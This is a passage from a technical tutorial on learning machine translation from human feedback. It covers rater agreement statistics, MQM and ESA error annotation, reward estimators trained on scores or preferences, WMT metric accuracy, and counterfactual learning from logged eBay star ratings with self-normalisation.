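Ben's harshness would cause trouble if a learner mixed his ratings with Anna's. He gives 3 to the best translation and she gives 3 to the mistranslation, so the learner would see two equally good translations. The remedy is to standardise each rater's scores, by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

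Anna's mean is 4 and Ben's is 2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.82. Standardising gives both of them scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and their alpha rises from 0 to 1. The best translation now gets 1.22 from Ben, and the mistranslation gets −1.22 from Anna. Standardising doesn't help Anna and Clara, who disagree about which translation is best, and their alpha stays at 0.58.

The correction assumes that all raters see translations of similar quality. If Ben had received worse translations than Anna, standardising would hide a real difference in quality. Pairwise choices can't be standardised in this way. A harsh rater can still pick the better of two translations, but other habits still affect the results, such as how readily someone chooses "no preference".

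### Agreement in the study

The table gives the results before and after standardising, and after two kinds of filtering.

| Ratings used | Raters | Alpha between raters | Mean alpha within raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point, as given | 16 | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Five-point, standardised | 16 | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Five-point, standardised, consistent raters only | 8 | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Five-point, standardised, disputed translations removed | 16 | 0.324 | 0.385 |
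| Pairwise, as given | 14 | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Pairwise, consistent raters only | 5 | 0.391 | 0.726 |
| Pairwise, disputed pairs removed | 14 | 0.352 | 0.572 |

Agreement between raters was low in both tasks, and almost the same in each before standardising. Standardising the ratings raised agreement from 0.231 to 0.282, the only statistically significant difference the researchers found between the unfiltered versions. Raters agreed with themselves more in the pairwise task (0.509) than in the other (0.401), but with so few raters the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

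The study therefore gives little support to the belief that comparisons are more reliable than scores, though it doesn't clearly establish the opposite. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that five-point ratings had proved more reliable, with an alpha of 0.51 against 0.39 for comparisons. But those figures come from the filtered data, where the two groups had different cut-offs and different numbers of raters.

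Alpha between raters and alpha within raters together give a rough idea of where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a rating combines a view of quality that all raters share, the rater's own lasting opinion of the translation, and a momentary error. Alpha between raters then estimates the share of variation due to the shared view, and alpha within raters estimates the share due to the shared view and the lasting opinion together. For standardised five-point ratings, about 28% of the variation would be shared, 12% personal and 60% momentary. For pairwise choices, the figures would be about 24%, 27% and 49%. A system that learns from a single user will therefore also learn that user's personal preferences, however many ratings it receives.

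### Easy and hard translations

Raters agreed most on translations that were clearly wrong or clearly right. One translation turned "der gemeldete AED", a defibrillator whose location someone had reported, into "the abalone aed". Its standardised ratings averaged −0.30, with a standard deviation of only 0.46. A correct translation about biological evolution averaged 1.12, with almost the same standard deviation.

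Raters disagreed about translations that omitted content. One German passage contained an instruction to find out how you would survive, followed by a statement that most players had kept the habits they learned in the game. The system's translation, "Find out how you would survive," is flawless English but leaves out the second half. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.31, nearly three times that of the defibrillator sentence. A rater who checks meaning will give such a translation a low rating, while one who mainly reads the English may hardly notice the omission.

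In the pairwise task, all raters preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", and "I gave my usual talk" to "I thought my usual talk". They split over whether some retirement plans "offered the people something between two to 59 different funds" or "offered people anything between two to 59 different funds". The average preference of 0.14 corresponds to a vote of eight to six. A vote this close doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are bad, but a five-point score would.

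The raters found comparing two translations slightly easier than scoring one on a five-point scale. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), they gave the pairwise task 5.69 on average and the five-point task 4.8. Those who scored single translations had trouble weighing different kinds of errors against each other and rating long sentences with a few serious mistakes. Those who compared pairs struggled when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

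### What filtering costs

Kreutzer and colleagues tried two ways of raising agreement. The first was to drop raters who contradicted themselves, using a minimum within-rater alpha of 0.49 for five-point ratings and 0.66 for pairwise choices. Agreement between the remaining raters rose to 0.506 for five-point ratings and 0.391 for pairwise choices. Since the filter selects raters for self-consistency rather than agreement with others, the increase suggests that careless raters caused much of the disagreement.

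However, the filter discarded half of the five-point raters and nine of the fourteen pairwise raters. With fewer raters, the average rating of each translation becomes less reliable. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ raters is approximately

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}.$$

Reliability is 0.86 with all sixteen five-point raters and 0.89 with only the eight consistent ones. For pairwise choices, it falls from 0.81 with all fourteen raters to 0.76 with the best five, because the gain in agreement doesn't make up for the lost votes. This fits the researchers' later finding that filtering out less consistent raters slightly improved their reward estimators for five-point ratings and slightly harmed them for pairwise choices. Filtering should help more when each translation gets only one rating, as is usually the case with ratings from a product's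 users. But it requires showing people some translations twice, which users may not tolerate.

The second filter kept all raters but removed the translations they disagreed about most, while retaining at least 70% of the translations. Alpha rose to 0.324 for five-point ratings and 0.352 for pairwise choices. This is weaker evidence of better data, because removing the largest disagreements directly lowers $D_o$. Alpha would rise even if the raters had disagreed about those translations purely by chance. The filter also disproportionately removes difficult cases. If it discards many translations with omissions, a reward estimator will have fewer examples of a mistake it must still recognise during training.

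Ratings are *valid* if they measure translation quality, and even perfect agreement would not show that they do. Raters who ignored the German and judged only the English could agree closely with each other and with their own earlier ratings. They would pass the first filter, but a system trained on their ratings could learn to write fluent sentences that leave out whatever is hard to translate.

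### From scores to marked errors

Professional evaluation has since moved away from asking for a single score. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), annotators, usually professional translators, mark each error in a translation and give it a category, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, usually with a penalty of 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error.

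If an annotator marks "light" in "light thunderstorm" as a major error, that translation loses 5 points. "Heavy storm" loses only 1 if the annotator marks the missing thunder as a minor error. MQM then ranks the two translations correctly, whereas sentence-BLEU scored the mistranslation higher. But a second annotator might mark the missing thunder as a major error, which would raise the penalty from 1 to 5. The annotators' marks would show why they disagree but would not resolve the disagreement.

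*Error Span Annotation* (ESA) is a simpler scheme. Annotators mark major and minor errors without naming their type, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100 themselves. Marking the errors first should make annotators less likely to overlook them when choosing the score. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a campaign that used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two. Every annotator also completed one fixed control task so the organisers could estimate individual bias and reliability.

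The next table shows how well the annotators' ESA scores on these control tasks correlated for translations from English. Differences in how harshly annotators score don't affect these correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with the alphas from 2018.

| Into | Annotators | Number | Seconds per passage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | selected crowd workers | 3 | 40 | 0.96 |
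| Bhojpuri | selected crowd workers | 4 | 97 | 0.85 |
| Icelandic | experienced translators | 5 | 62 | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | selected crowd workers | 2 | 23 | 0.64 |
| Estonian | professional translators | 8 | 90 | 0.53 |
| Japanese | professional translators or linguists | 40 | 89 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | professional translators or linguists | 39 | 96 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | selected crowd workers | 4 | 57 | 0.17 |

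Professionals did not consistently agree more than crowd workers, and Kocmi and colleagues found that annotation speed didn't predict agreement. The comparison between professionals and crowd workers is rough because each language had its own annotators and mix of good and bad systems, but it shows that a high correlation doesn't prove expertise.

The Egyptian Arabic figure is high because many of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, also found an alpha above 0.90 for this language in the WMT 2025 data. They estimate that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the instructions told annotators to give such translations a zero. When annotators agree on that many zeros, alpha can be high even if they disagree completely about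 the other translations. If the other 40% received random scores with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, alpha would still be about 0.97.

Elsewhere, agreement on ESA scores was below 0.667 for nearly all languages and types of text. Agreement was no better with MQM. Almaghout and colleagues had professionals annotate translated web pages in 70 language pairs, with two independent annotations of every passage. Only a few pairs reached 0.667, among them Russian into English and Chinese into English. For English into Hindi and Thai, alpha was negative or close to zero, which suggests something went wrong in one of the two rounds. The researchers caution that the customary threshold may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. Their passages were also far longer than the single sentences of 2018, often well over 100 words, which gives annotators more chances to disagree.

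Annotators also differ over where the errors are. A common measure of agreement is F1, which combines the shares of each annotator's marks that the other also made, and is 1 if they match completely. On MQM data from WMT 2023, F1 was only 0.51, even though a single character of overlap counted as a match. When the severity also had to match, it was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore supplements such scores with a version of Krippendorff's alpha for annotators who choose where their marks start and end.

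Overlooked errors also make ratings less valid. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA marks with those of highly skilled professional translators who used the paper's own procedure, RATE. The translators' marks covered 90% of the errors the WMT annotators found, but the WMT marks covered only 21% of the translators'. People who mark more text will cover more of anyone else's marks, so some of this gap may reflect the translators' stricter standard. Still, two WMT annotators could agree that a passage was nearly perfect because both missed the same mistakes.

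A newer protocol combines the two formats from the 2018 study. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each and give each a score. In a test with English–Japanese translations from twelve models, this was faster and less noisy than rating translations one at a time. Unlike a preference alone, the scores also give information about absolute quality.

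Checking such improvements requires repeated annotation, which is expensive. WMT's ESA release for 2026 contains 561,481 marked errors, but *In the Blind* (2026) reports that only 19.2% of the combinations of passage and system received more than one annotation. Agreement can be checked directly only on those combinations.

### Learning from marks

Marks could also make better rewards, because they show which words deserve credit. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that users highlight the correct parts of a translation. Their system then trains on its own translation with a weight $w_t$ for each word:

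$$\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The weight is 1 for highlighted words and 0 for all others. In "light thunderstorm over the capital", a user would highlight everything except "light", and training would reinforce only those four words.

No real highlights were available, so the researchers simulated them by marking the longest word sequence that a translation shared with its reference. On English–Spanish e-commerce text, the starting model had a BLEU score of 32.7. Training it on its own translations without feedback raised this to 35.6, the best sentence-level feedback raised it to 36.2, and highlights raised it to 38.8. On German–English news, the corresponding scores were 30.6, 31.4, 31.6 and 32.3. However, the sentence-level method was a fairly weak competitor because its weights were never negative, so it lacked the benefit of a reward baseline.

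BLEU hardly changed when the simulated users failed to highlight a quarter of the correct words. Wrong highlights did more harm. English–Spanish BLEU fell to 38.1 when 10% of the highlighted words were incorrect, and to 35.6, the same as without feedback, when 50% were.

Petrushkov and colleagues expected highlighting to be easier than rating and to lead to fewer mistakes, but they didn't test this on people. The low agreement in error marking is a reason for caution, but an F1 of 0.51 doesn't mean that half of all highlights would be wrong, because most words in a decent translation are correct. If one word in ten is wrong and a user highlights all the correct words and half of the wrong ones, about 5% of the highlighted words are wrong. A careless user would approve many more wrong words in a poor translation.

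## Training a reward estimator on human ratings

People can't rate every translation the policy samples, so Kreutzer and colleagues used their 2018 ratings to train reward estimators. Each estimator had to learn from 800 rated translations how to score new ones without a reference.

Quality estimation systems already scored translations without a reference, mostly to predict how much editing each translation would need. Kreutzer and colleagues considered the best of these systems unsuitable for reinforcement learning because the systems relied on linguistic features, stacked networks or corrected translations. The estimator has to be simple enough to score new translations while the policy trains.

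### Making one label from sixteen ratings

Sixteen people rated each translation, but training an estimator requires a single target score, or *label*, per translation. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each rater's scores, averaged them across raters, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The next table shows these steps for the three raters from the earlier example.

| Translation | Anna, standardised | Ben, standardised | Clara, standardised | Average | Label |
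|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy thunderstorm … | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| heavy storm … | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| light thunderstorm … | −1.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0.0 |

The labels are relative to the collection, so "Light thunderstorm" gets 0 because it is the worst translation here, although Anna and Clara both gave it 3 out of 5. For the pairwise task, the label is the share of raters who preferred each translation in a pair.

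### From two sentences to one score

The estimator splits both sentences into words and word fragments. It represents each piece by 500 numbers, which the researchers computed beforehand from the contexts in which the piece appears in WMT text and kept fixed during training. They added ten more numbers to mark whether the piece is an unfinished fragment, because a bad translation may join fragments into a word that doesn't exist.

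Two recurrent networks, one for the source and one for the translation, then read their sentences in both directions, so the output at each position also reflects the surrounding words. The estimator joins the two outputs at each position and applies 700 filters, 50 for each window width from 2 to 15 positions. The wider windows can cover corresponding words that appear in different places in German and English. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, and the estimator keeps only its strongest response in the sentence. A final layer combines the 700 responses into one score.

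This last layer alone has 700 weights, almost as many as there were rated translations, so the model can easily memorise its training data. To limit this, Kreutzer and colleagues used dropout, which switches off a random half of the 700 responses at each training step.

### Fitting scores and fitting preferences

For five-point ratings, training minimises the mean squared difference between the labels $r$ and the predictions $\hat r$:

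$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(r_i - \hat r_i\big)^2$$

Suppose the estimator predicts 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for the three translations, whose labels are 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The errors are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and the loss is (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.16)/3 = 0.097. Training raises the first two predictions and lowers the third, which changes most because its error is largest. If very similar translations have conflicting labels, predicting their average gives the smallest squared error, so the estimator can smooth out some of the rating noise.

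Preferences provide no target score, so Kreutzer and colleagues used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one translation to the other:

$$\hat P(y^1 \succ y^2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y^1)}}{e^{\hat r(y^1)} + e^{\hat r(y^2)}}$$

If $Q$ is the share of raters who preferred $y^1$, the loss for the pair is

$$L = -Q \log \hat P - (1 - Q)\log(1 - \hat P).$$

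If the model scores "heavy thunderstorm" 0.7 and "light thunderstorm" 0.4, it predicts a preference of 0.57 for "heavy thunderstorm", the better translation. If 12 of 14 raters chose it, $Q$ is 0.86 and the loss is 0.60. Training widens the gap between the scores to log(12/2) = 1.79, where the prediction matches the vote. The loss for this pair can't fall below 0.41 because the raters disagreed.

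The loss depends only on the gap between the two translations' scores, so scores of 10.7 and 10.4 would give the same loss as 0.7 and 0.4. Because both translations in each pair have the same source sentence, the preference data don't determine how high the scores for one source sentence should be compared with those for another.

### Ninety thousand extra translations

To keep the estimators from overfitting to the small set of ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues added auxiliary data that required no raters. They used their out-of-domain system to translate 10,000 source sentences from the general WMT data. They took nine candidates from the system's ranked list for each sentence and scored all 90,000 by sentence-BLEU. For the pairwise estimators, they compared the scores of two candidates for the same sentence.

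Each training batch came from the auxiliary data with probability 0.8 and from the rated translations otherwise. Training still used each rated item more than 20 times as often as each auxiliary item, because the auxiliary dataset was much larger.

The estimators trained on human ratings learned from simulated rewards in four batches out of five. Any effect of using human instead of simulated labels must come from the remaining fifth, so the two kinds of estimator are more alike than one would expect from their names. The estimators trained on human ratings also learned the errors of sentence-BLEU, such as its high score for "light thunderstorm".

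Auxiliary data was probably less useful for preferences. Kreutzer and colleagues turned two sentence-BLEU scores into a simulated preference with the same exponential formula, but these scores range only from 0 to 1. A translation identical to the reference therefore gets a preference of at most 0.73 over one that shares nothing with it. For scores of 1.0 and 0.75, the simulated preference is 0.56, close to chance. Human votes could be unanimous, so fitting the two data sources required very different gaps between estimated scores for translations of similar quality.

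### Correlation with edit distance

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the estimators on 1,314 other translations. They compared the predictions with Translation Edit Rate (TER), the number of edits needed to turn a translation into its reference, divided by the length of the reference. A lower TER indicates a better translation, so a useful estimator's predictions correlate negatively with it.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are no ties,

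$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Here −1 would mean that the estimator ranked all translations exactly as TER did, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated.

| Labels for the rated translations | Regression on scores | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated (sentence-BLEU) | −0.257 | −0.131 |
| Human | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| Human, consistent raters only | −0.234 | −0.126 |

All the correlations are weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.219 means that the estimator and TER rank about 57% of pairs the same way, and −0.131 means about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected overfitting to the small training set, especially for the pairwise models.

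Regression did better with simulated labels than with human ones, but the test favours simulated labels. The simulated labels come from sentence-BLEU and the test uses TER, and both measure how closely a translation matches the words of a reference. If a five-word reference contains "heavy thunderstorm", a translation that differs only in saying "heavy storm" or "light thunderstorm" has a TER of 0.2, because one word in five is different. An estimator that had learned from human ratings to score the mistranslation "light thunderstorm" lower would not do better in this test.

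With preferences, the model trained on simulated labels lost its advantage over the model trained on human votes. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested that preferences computed from sentence-BLEU against a single reference are less expressive than the votes of several raters. This fits the narrow range of the simulated preferences, but it doesn't explain why the model trained on human votes was equally poor.

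Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the correlations by only 0.015 for regression and 0.005 for preferences. With 1,314 test translations, the sampling error of each correlation is about 0.03, so neither change is good evidence for or against filtering. The difference of about 0.09 between the correlations for human scores and human preferences is harder to attribute to chance. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that scores are more useful than preferences for estimating translation quality.

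Small collections of ratings remain common for languages with few resources. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues (2026) trained estimators on 1,499 to 4,000 rated translations per language pair, which they consider far too few to build a strong system by the usual methods. They started from language models of up to 4 billion parameters that had already been trained on other text. For English–Malayalam, three annotators scored each translation and added brief remarks, such as which phrase was missing. The estimator had to describe the errors as well as predict the score, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for both. For example, a predicted score within 10 points of the annotators' average on a 100-point scale earned at least 0.9 for that part of the reward. Sindhujan and colleagues report that their estimators outperformed larger language models and the leading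 learned metrics on this language pair.

### Ranking translations of the same sentence

The 2018 test calculated Spearman's correlation over a single ranking of all 1,314 translations. An estimator can do well on such a test by recognising which source sentences are difficult, because long, ungrammatical sentences usually get worse translations than short, simple ones. But reinforcement learning has to make some translations of a given sentence more likely than others, and never involves choosing between translations of different sentences.

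To see what follows for the policy gradient, separate the estimator's error into a part $c(x)$, which is the same for every translation of source $x$, and a part $e(x,y)$, which depends on the translation:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x) + e(x,y)$$

The error $c(x)$ cancels out of the average update, as a reward baseline does. It can make individual updates noisier, but the learner can remove it by subtracting the average reward of several translations of the same sentence. The error $e(x,y)$ doesn't cancel in this way, so it can change the direction of learning.

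In the following example, two estimators score three translations each of an easy and a hard sentence.

| Translation | True quality | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, best | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Easy sentence, middling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Easy sentence, worst | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hard sentence, best | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hard sentence, middling | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
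| Hard sentence, worst | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Rank correlation with true quality | | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| Pairs for the same source in the right order | | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Estimator A has a much higher correlation than B because it scores every translation of the easy sentence higher than every translation of the hard one. But it ranks the translations of each sentence in reverse. A policy that initially gives each sentence's translations equal probability has an average quality of 0.55. If the policy can learn each sentence independently, training on A eventually lowers this average to 0.45, because A gives the highest reward to the worst translation of each sentence. Training on B raises it to 0.65.

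The same problem affects the 2018 comparison of scores and preferences. Regression learns the general level of each sentence's translations, which raises its correlation in the pooled test. The pairwise loss does not determine that level, so a pairwise estimator could order every sentence's translations correctly and still have a correlation near zero. Part of the 0.09 gap may therefore come from the test rather than from a difference in how useful the estimators are for reinforcement learning.

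It probably isn't the whole explanation, since the regression estimators also produced slightly better translation systems. However, the learner subtracted a running average of all rewards, not a separate average for each sentence. Arbitrary differences in reward level between sentences would have made its updates noisier, so the pairwise estimators may have been at a disadvantage in training translation systems too.

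Organisers of metric competitions have met the same problem. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites earlier research showing that pooling translations of different sources can make comparisons between metrics unfair. That research used "sentinel" metrics, which are designed without information essential for judging a translation. WMT now compares only translations of the same source when it measures accuracy on individual passages.

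### Ratings or preferences

The two kinds of human data in the 2018 experiment also differed in quantity. The five-point task produced 16,000 ratings, counting repeated items, and the pairwise task produced 7,000 choices. After averaging, the regression estimator had a label for each of 800 translations, while the pairwise estimator had one for each of 400 pairs. This difference matters because the researchers blamed overfitting for the low correlations. The experiment compares two ways of collecting feedback on the same translations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training loss.

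Scores can also be turned into preferences. If people rate five translations of one sentence, their scores give ten pairs to compare. Preferences can't be turned back into scores, because they don't show how good either translation is. But when the same person judges both translations, the preference doesn't depend on how harsh or generous that person is. Preferences also remove differences in difficulty between source sentences, which on average don't affect the policy gradient.

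Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, make the case for training on preferences. They argue that regression on absolute scores is unreliable because human ratings are noisy, and they cite agreement between professional annotators of only 0.2 to 0.45 on Kendall's tau. Without ties, this would mean that two annotators put between 60% and about 72% of pairs in the same order. Their metric, ReMedy, learns from pairs of translations $y^+$ and $y^-$ of the same source, where people rated $y^+$ higher. Its loss is

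$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-) - m\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two human ratings. With $m = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss for a unanimous vote. The margin $m$ demands a wider gap between estimated scores when people saw a bigger difference in quality. For scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.55 without a margin and 0.97 with a margin of 0.8.

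Because every pair has a definite winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two translations' scores widens. In a version without a margin or limit on the scores, the average score rose to 17.18. Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores outside −3 to 3, which reduced the average to 1.33 and raised the accuracy on individual passages from 52.2% to 54.9%. Adding the margin raised accuracy only to 55.2%, so knowing which translation people rated higher was nearly as useful as also knowing by how much.

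COMET-22 is a standard metric trained by regression. A small version of ReMedy with the same base model was 55.4% accurate on individual passages, against 54.5% for COMET-22, and about 3 points more accurate at ranking whole systems. The improvement may not come entirely from the loss, because the two metrics weren't necessarily trained on the same ratings. COMET-22 used WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other collection, while Tan and Monz used WMT ratings from 2017 onwards.

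These findings are compatible with those of 2018. Tan and Monz derived their preferences from existing scores, rather than asking people to compare two translations, and used the differences between scores as margins. Their results support training on comparisons, and the 2018 results support asking people for scores, so a project could do both. But converting scores into preferences doesn't remove a harsh rater's influence if different people rated the two translations.

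The advantage of comparisons over regression is also small relative to the effect of the base model. On professional annotations from WMT 2024, the largest ReMedy model reached an average accuracy of 60.2% over three language pairs, compared with 58.5% for Google's regression metric MetricX-24. MetricX-25 still uses regression, but with a newer language model and a revised training procedure, and it averages 60.8% on the same data. That figure slightly overstates its accuracy, because Google used these data to choose the final version of the model.

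### How current learned metrics are trained

COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX are effectively reward estimators. Like the 2018 regression models, they predict human scores, but they start with multilingual language models and are trained on many years of WMT ratings. The WMT 2022 test data alone cover 392,647 translated segments.

COMET-22 converts the source, the translation and a reference into vectors and predicts a score from all three. CometKiwi uses no reference and processes the source and the translation together. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that both learned from *direct assessments*, in which people score a translation from 0 to 100.

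*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer, two-stage procedure for training a model with 12 billion parameters. The first stage resembles the 2018 preparation of ratings, but on a far larger scale. The researchers standardised direct assessments from 2015 to 2023, averaged them for each translation and limited the results to the range from −1 to 1. In the second stage, they mixed unstandardised direct assessments with MQM scores from professional annotators, and a label in the input indicated which type of score to predict. Both stages included artificial examples of failures that are rare in WMT data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source.

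Combining the two types of judgment worked better than using either alone. For Japanese–Chinese, reference-based versions of the metric had an accuracy of 54.5% after training on direct assessments, 56.4% after training on MQM scores, and 58.2% after the full procedure. For English–German, the figures were 50.4%, 54.7% and 55.7%. Juraska and colleagues ran each version only once, but the results suggest that cheap ratings, mostly from non-experts, remain useful when more careful judgments are available.

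According to Tan and Monz, however, earlier research on MetricX found that standardising improved accuracy on individual passages but could harm the ranking of whole systems. For a reward, accuracy on individual passages matters more.

### Recent accuracy within the same source

The accuracy figures above come from a measure that compares pairs of translations of the same source. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) explains that it gives credit for correct rankings and for correctly predicted ties:

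$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correctly ordered pairs} + \text{correctly predicted ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A metric with finely graded scores almost never predicts an exact tie, so a calibration step treats very small differences as ties. Lavie and colleagues used this measure in 2025. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Metric | Information used besides the translation | Learned from human scores | Accuracy |
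|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | reference | no | 55.8% |
| chrF | reference | no | 55.4% |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | yes | 53.9% |
| MetricX-25 | source, and reference if available | yes | 53.0% |
| MetricX-25-QE | source | yes | 52.4% |
| SENTINEL-CAND | none | yes | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | source | no | 48.9% |
| CometKiwi | source | yes | 48.4% |
| SENTINEL-SRC | source, but not the translation | yes | 19.3% |

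SENTINEL-SRC ignores the translation, so it gives every translation of a source the same score and always predicts a tie. Its accuracy is therefore the share of pairs that annotators rated equally, 19.3%. A random ranking without ties would be right on about half of the other pairs, for an accuracy of about 40%. All the other metrics are more accurate than that, by at most 16 points.

On these data, CometKiwi was less accurate than SENTINEL-CAND, even though CometKiwi has access to the source and SENTINEL-CAND scores the translation without using the source or a reference. A metric that uses only the translation can detect clumsy language, but it can't check the meaning, so it would miss that "light thunderstorm" should have been "heavy thunderstorm".

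The 2025 results were unusual because two metrics that weren't trained on human scores came first. Like chrF, YiSi-1 compares the translation with a reference, but it compares the meanings of words instead of character sequences. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain the result, but they point out that the passages were longer and more difficult than in earlier years, and that the languages and translation quality varied more. The organisers also selected passages for human evaluation by how much the systems' translations differed in chrF, which may have favoured metrics based on overlap with a reference.

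Accuracy counts every reversed pair equally, while the policy gradient depends on how far apart the rewards are. Rewarding a serious mistranslation above a correct translation does much more harm than reversing two nearly equal translations. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for this by correlating the difference between the metric's scores with the difference between the human scores for pairs of translations of the same source. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that WMT adopted a version of this measure for 2026, and that chrF reached a correlation of 0.601 on the eight priority language pairs.

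The human scores for that test came from Contrastive ESA, as WMT (2026) announced. Annotators see translations of the same source side by side, so an estimator can learn from direct comparisons between them. But WMT's translations come from many systems. Samples from a single policy are more alike, so an estimator may rank them less accurately than its WMT results suggest.

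## Learning from logged star ratings: the eBay study

The controlled study collected ratings for 800 translations, but a commercial translation service can collect far more from its users at almost no cost. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a neural system with about 148,000 star ratings from eBay customers. The ratings came from a *log*, a stored record of translations that an older system had produced. Learning from such a log requires a different objective from the policy gradient, and this objective fails in different ways.

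### Why services log only their best translation

Commercial services avoid sampling translations and updating after every rating, which are both parts of bandit learning. Sampling would show some customers a worse translation than the service could offer. Updating after every rating would slow the service down and prevent engineers from testing a new version before customers used it. Some ratings may also be malicious or unrepresentative. In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what can go wrong.

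Services therefore display the most probable translation, store it with its rating, and leave training for later. But the log then contains only the old system's choices. If the old system had sampled, developers could correct for this by weighting each reward:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability that the old system produced the translation. If the old system produced a translation 20% of the time and the new policy would produce it 10% of the time, each rating of that translation counts half. The weighted average equals, in expectation, the reward the new policy would have earned. A system that always displays its best translation has $\mu = 1$ for that translation and 0 for every other, so no weighting can recover the missing ratings.

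Earlier theory had shown that learning from a log is impossible unless the old system explored enough alternatives. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* that the variety of source sentences can partly replace this exploration. The same system may translate "Gewitter" as "storm" in one sentence and "thunderstorm" in another, depending on the context. The ratings of the two sentences give some information about which word is better, although the sentences also differ in other ways.

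### Two degenerate solutions

With $\mu = 1$, the objective is the average of reward times probability:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose a log contains two translations. The first is "heavy thunderstorm over the capital", with a reward of 0.9. The second translates "Leichter Regen an der Küste" (light rain on the coast) as "light snow on the coast", with a reward of 0.1. The table gives the values of this plain objective and a corrected version for several policies.

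| Probability of "heavy thunderstorm …" | Probability of "light snow …" | Plain objective | Self-normalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

The plain objective is highest when both translations have a probability of 1, although the second one is wrong. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that, for any log with positive rewards, giving every logged translation a probability of 1 maximizes this objective. In online learning, a bad translation competes for probability with better ones that the policy also samples, but this log has no rated alternative to "light snow".

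Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this *propensity overfitting* and show that it depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, they become −0.1 and −0.9, and the plain objective is highest when the policy avoids both translations, including the good one.

Their remedy, *self-normalisation*, divides by the total probability of the logged translations:

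$$V = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to $V$ and changes nothing else. Differentiating with respect to the probability $p_i$ of one logged translation gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial p_i} = \frac{r_i - V}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

Self-normalisation therefore works like a reward baseline. When both translations have a probability of 0.5, $V$ is 0.5 and the derivatives are +0.4 and −0.4, so training raises the probability of the good translation and lowers that of the bad one.

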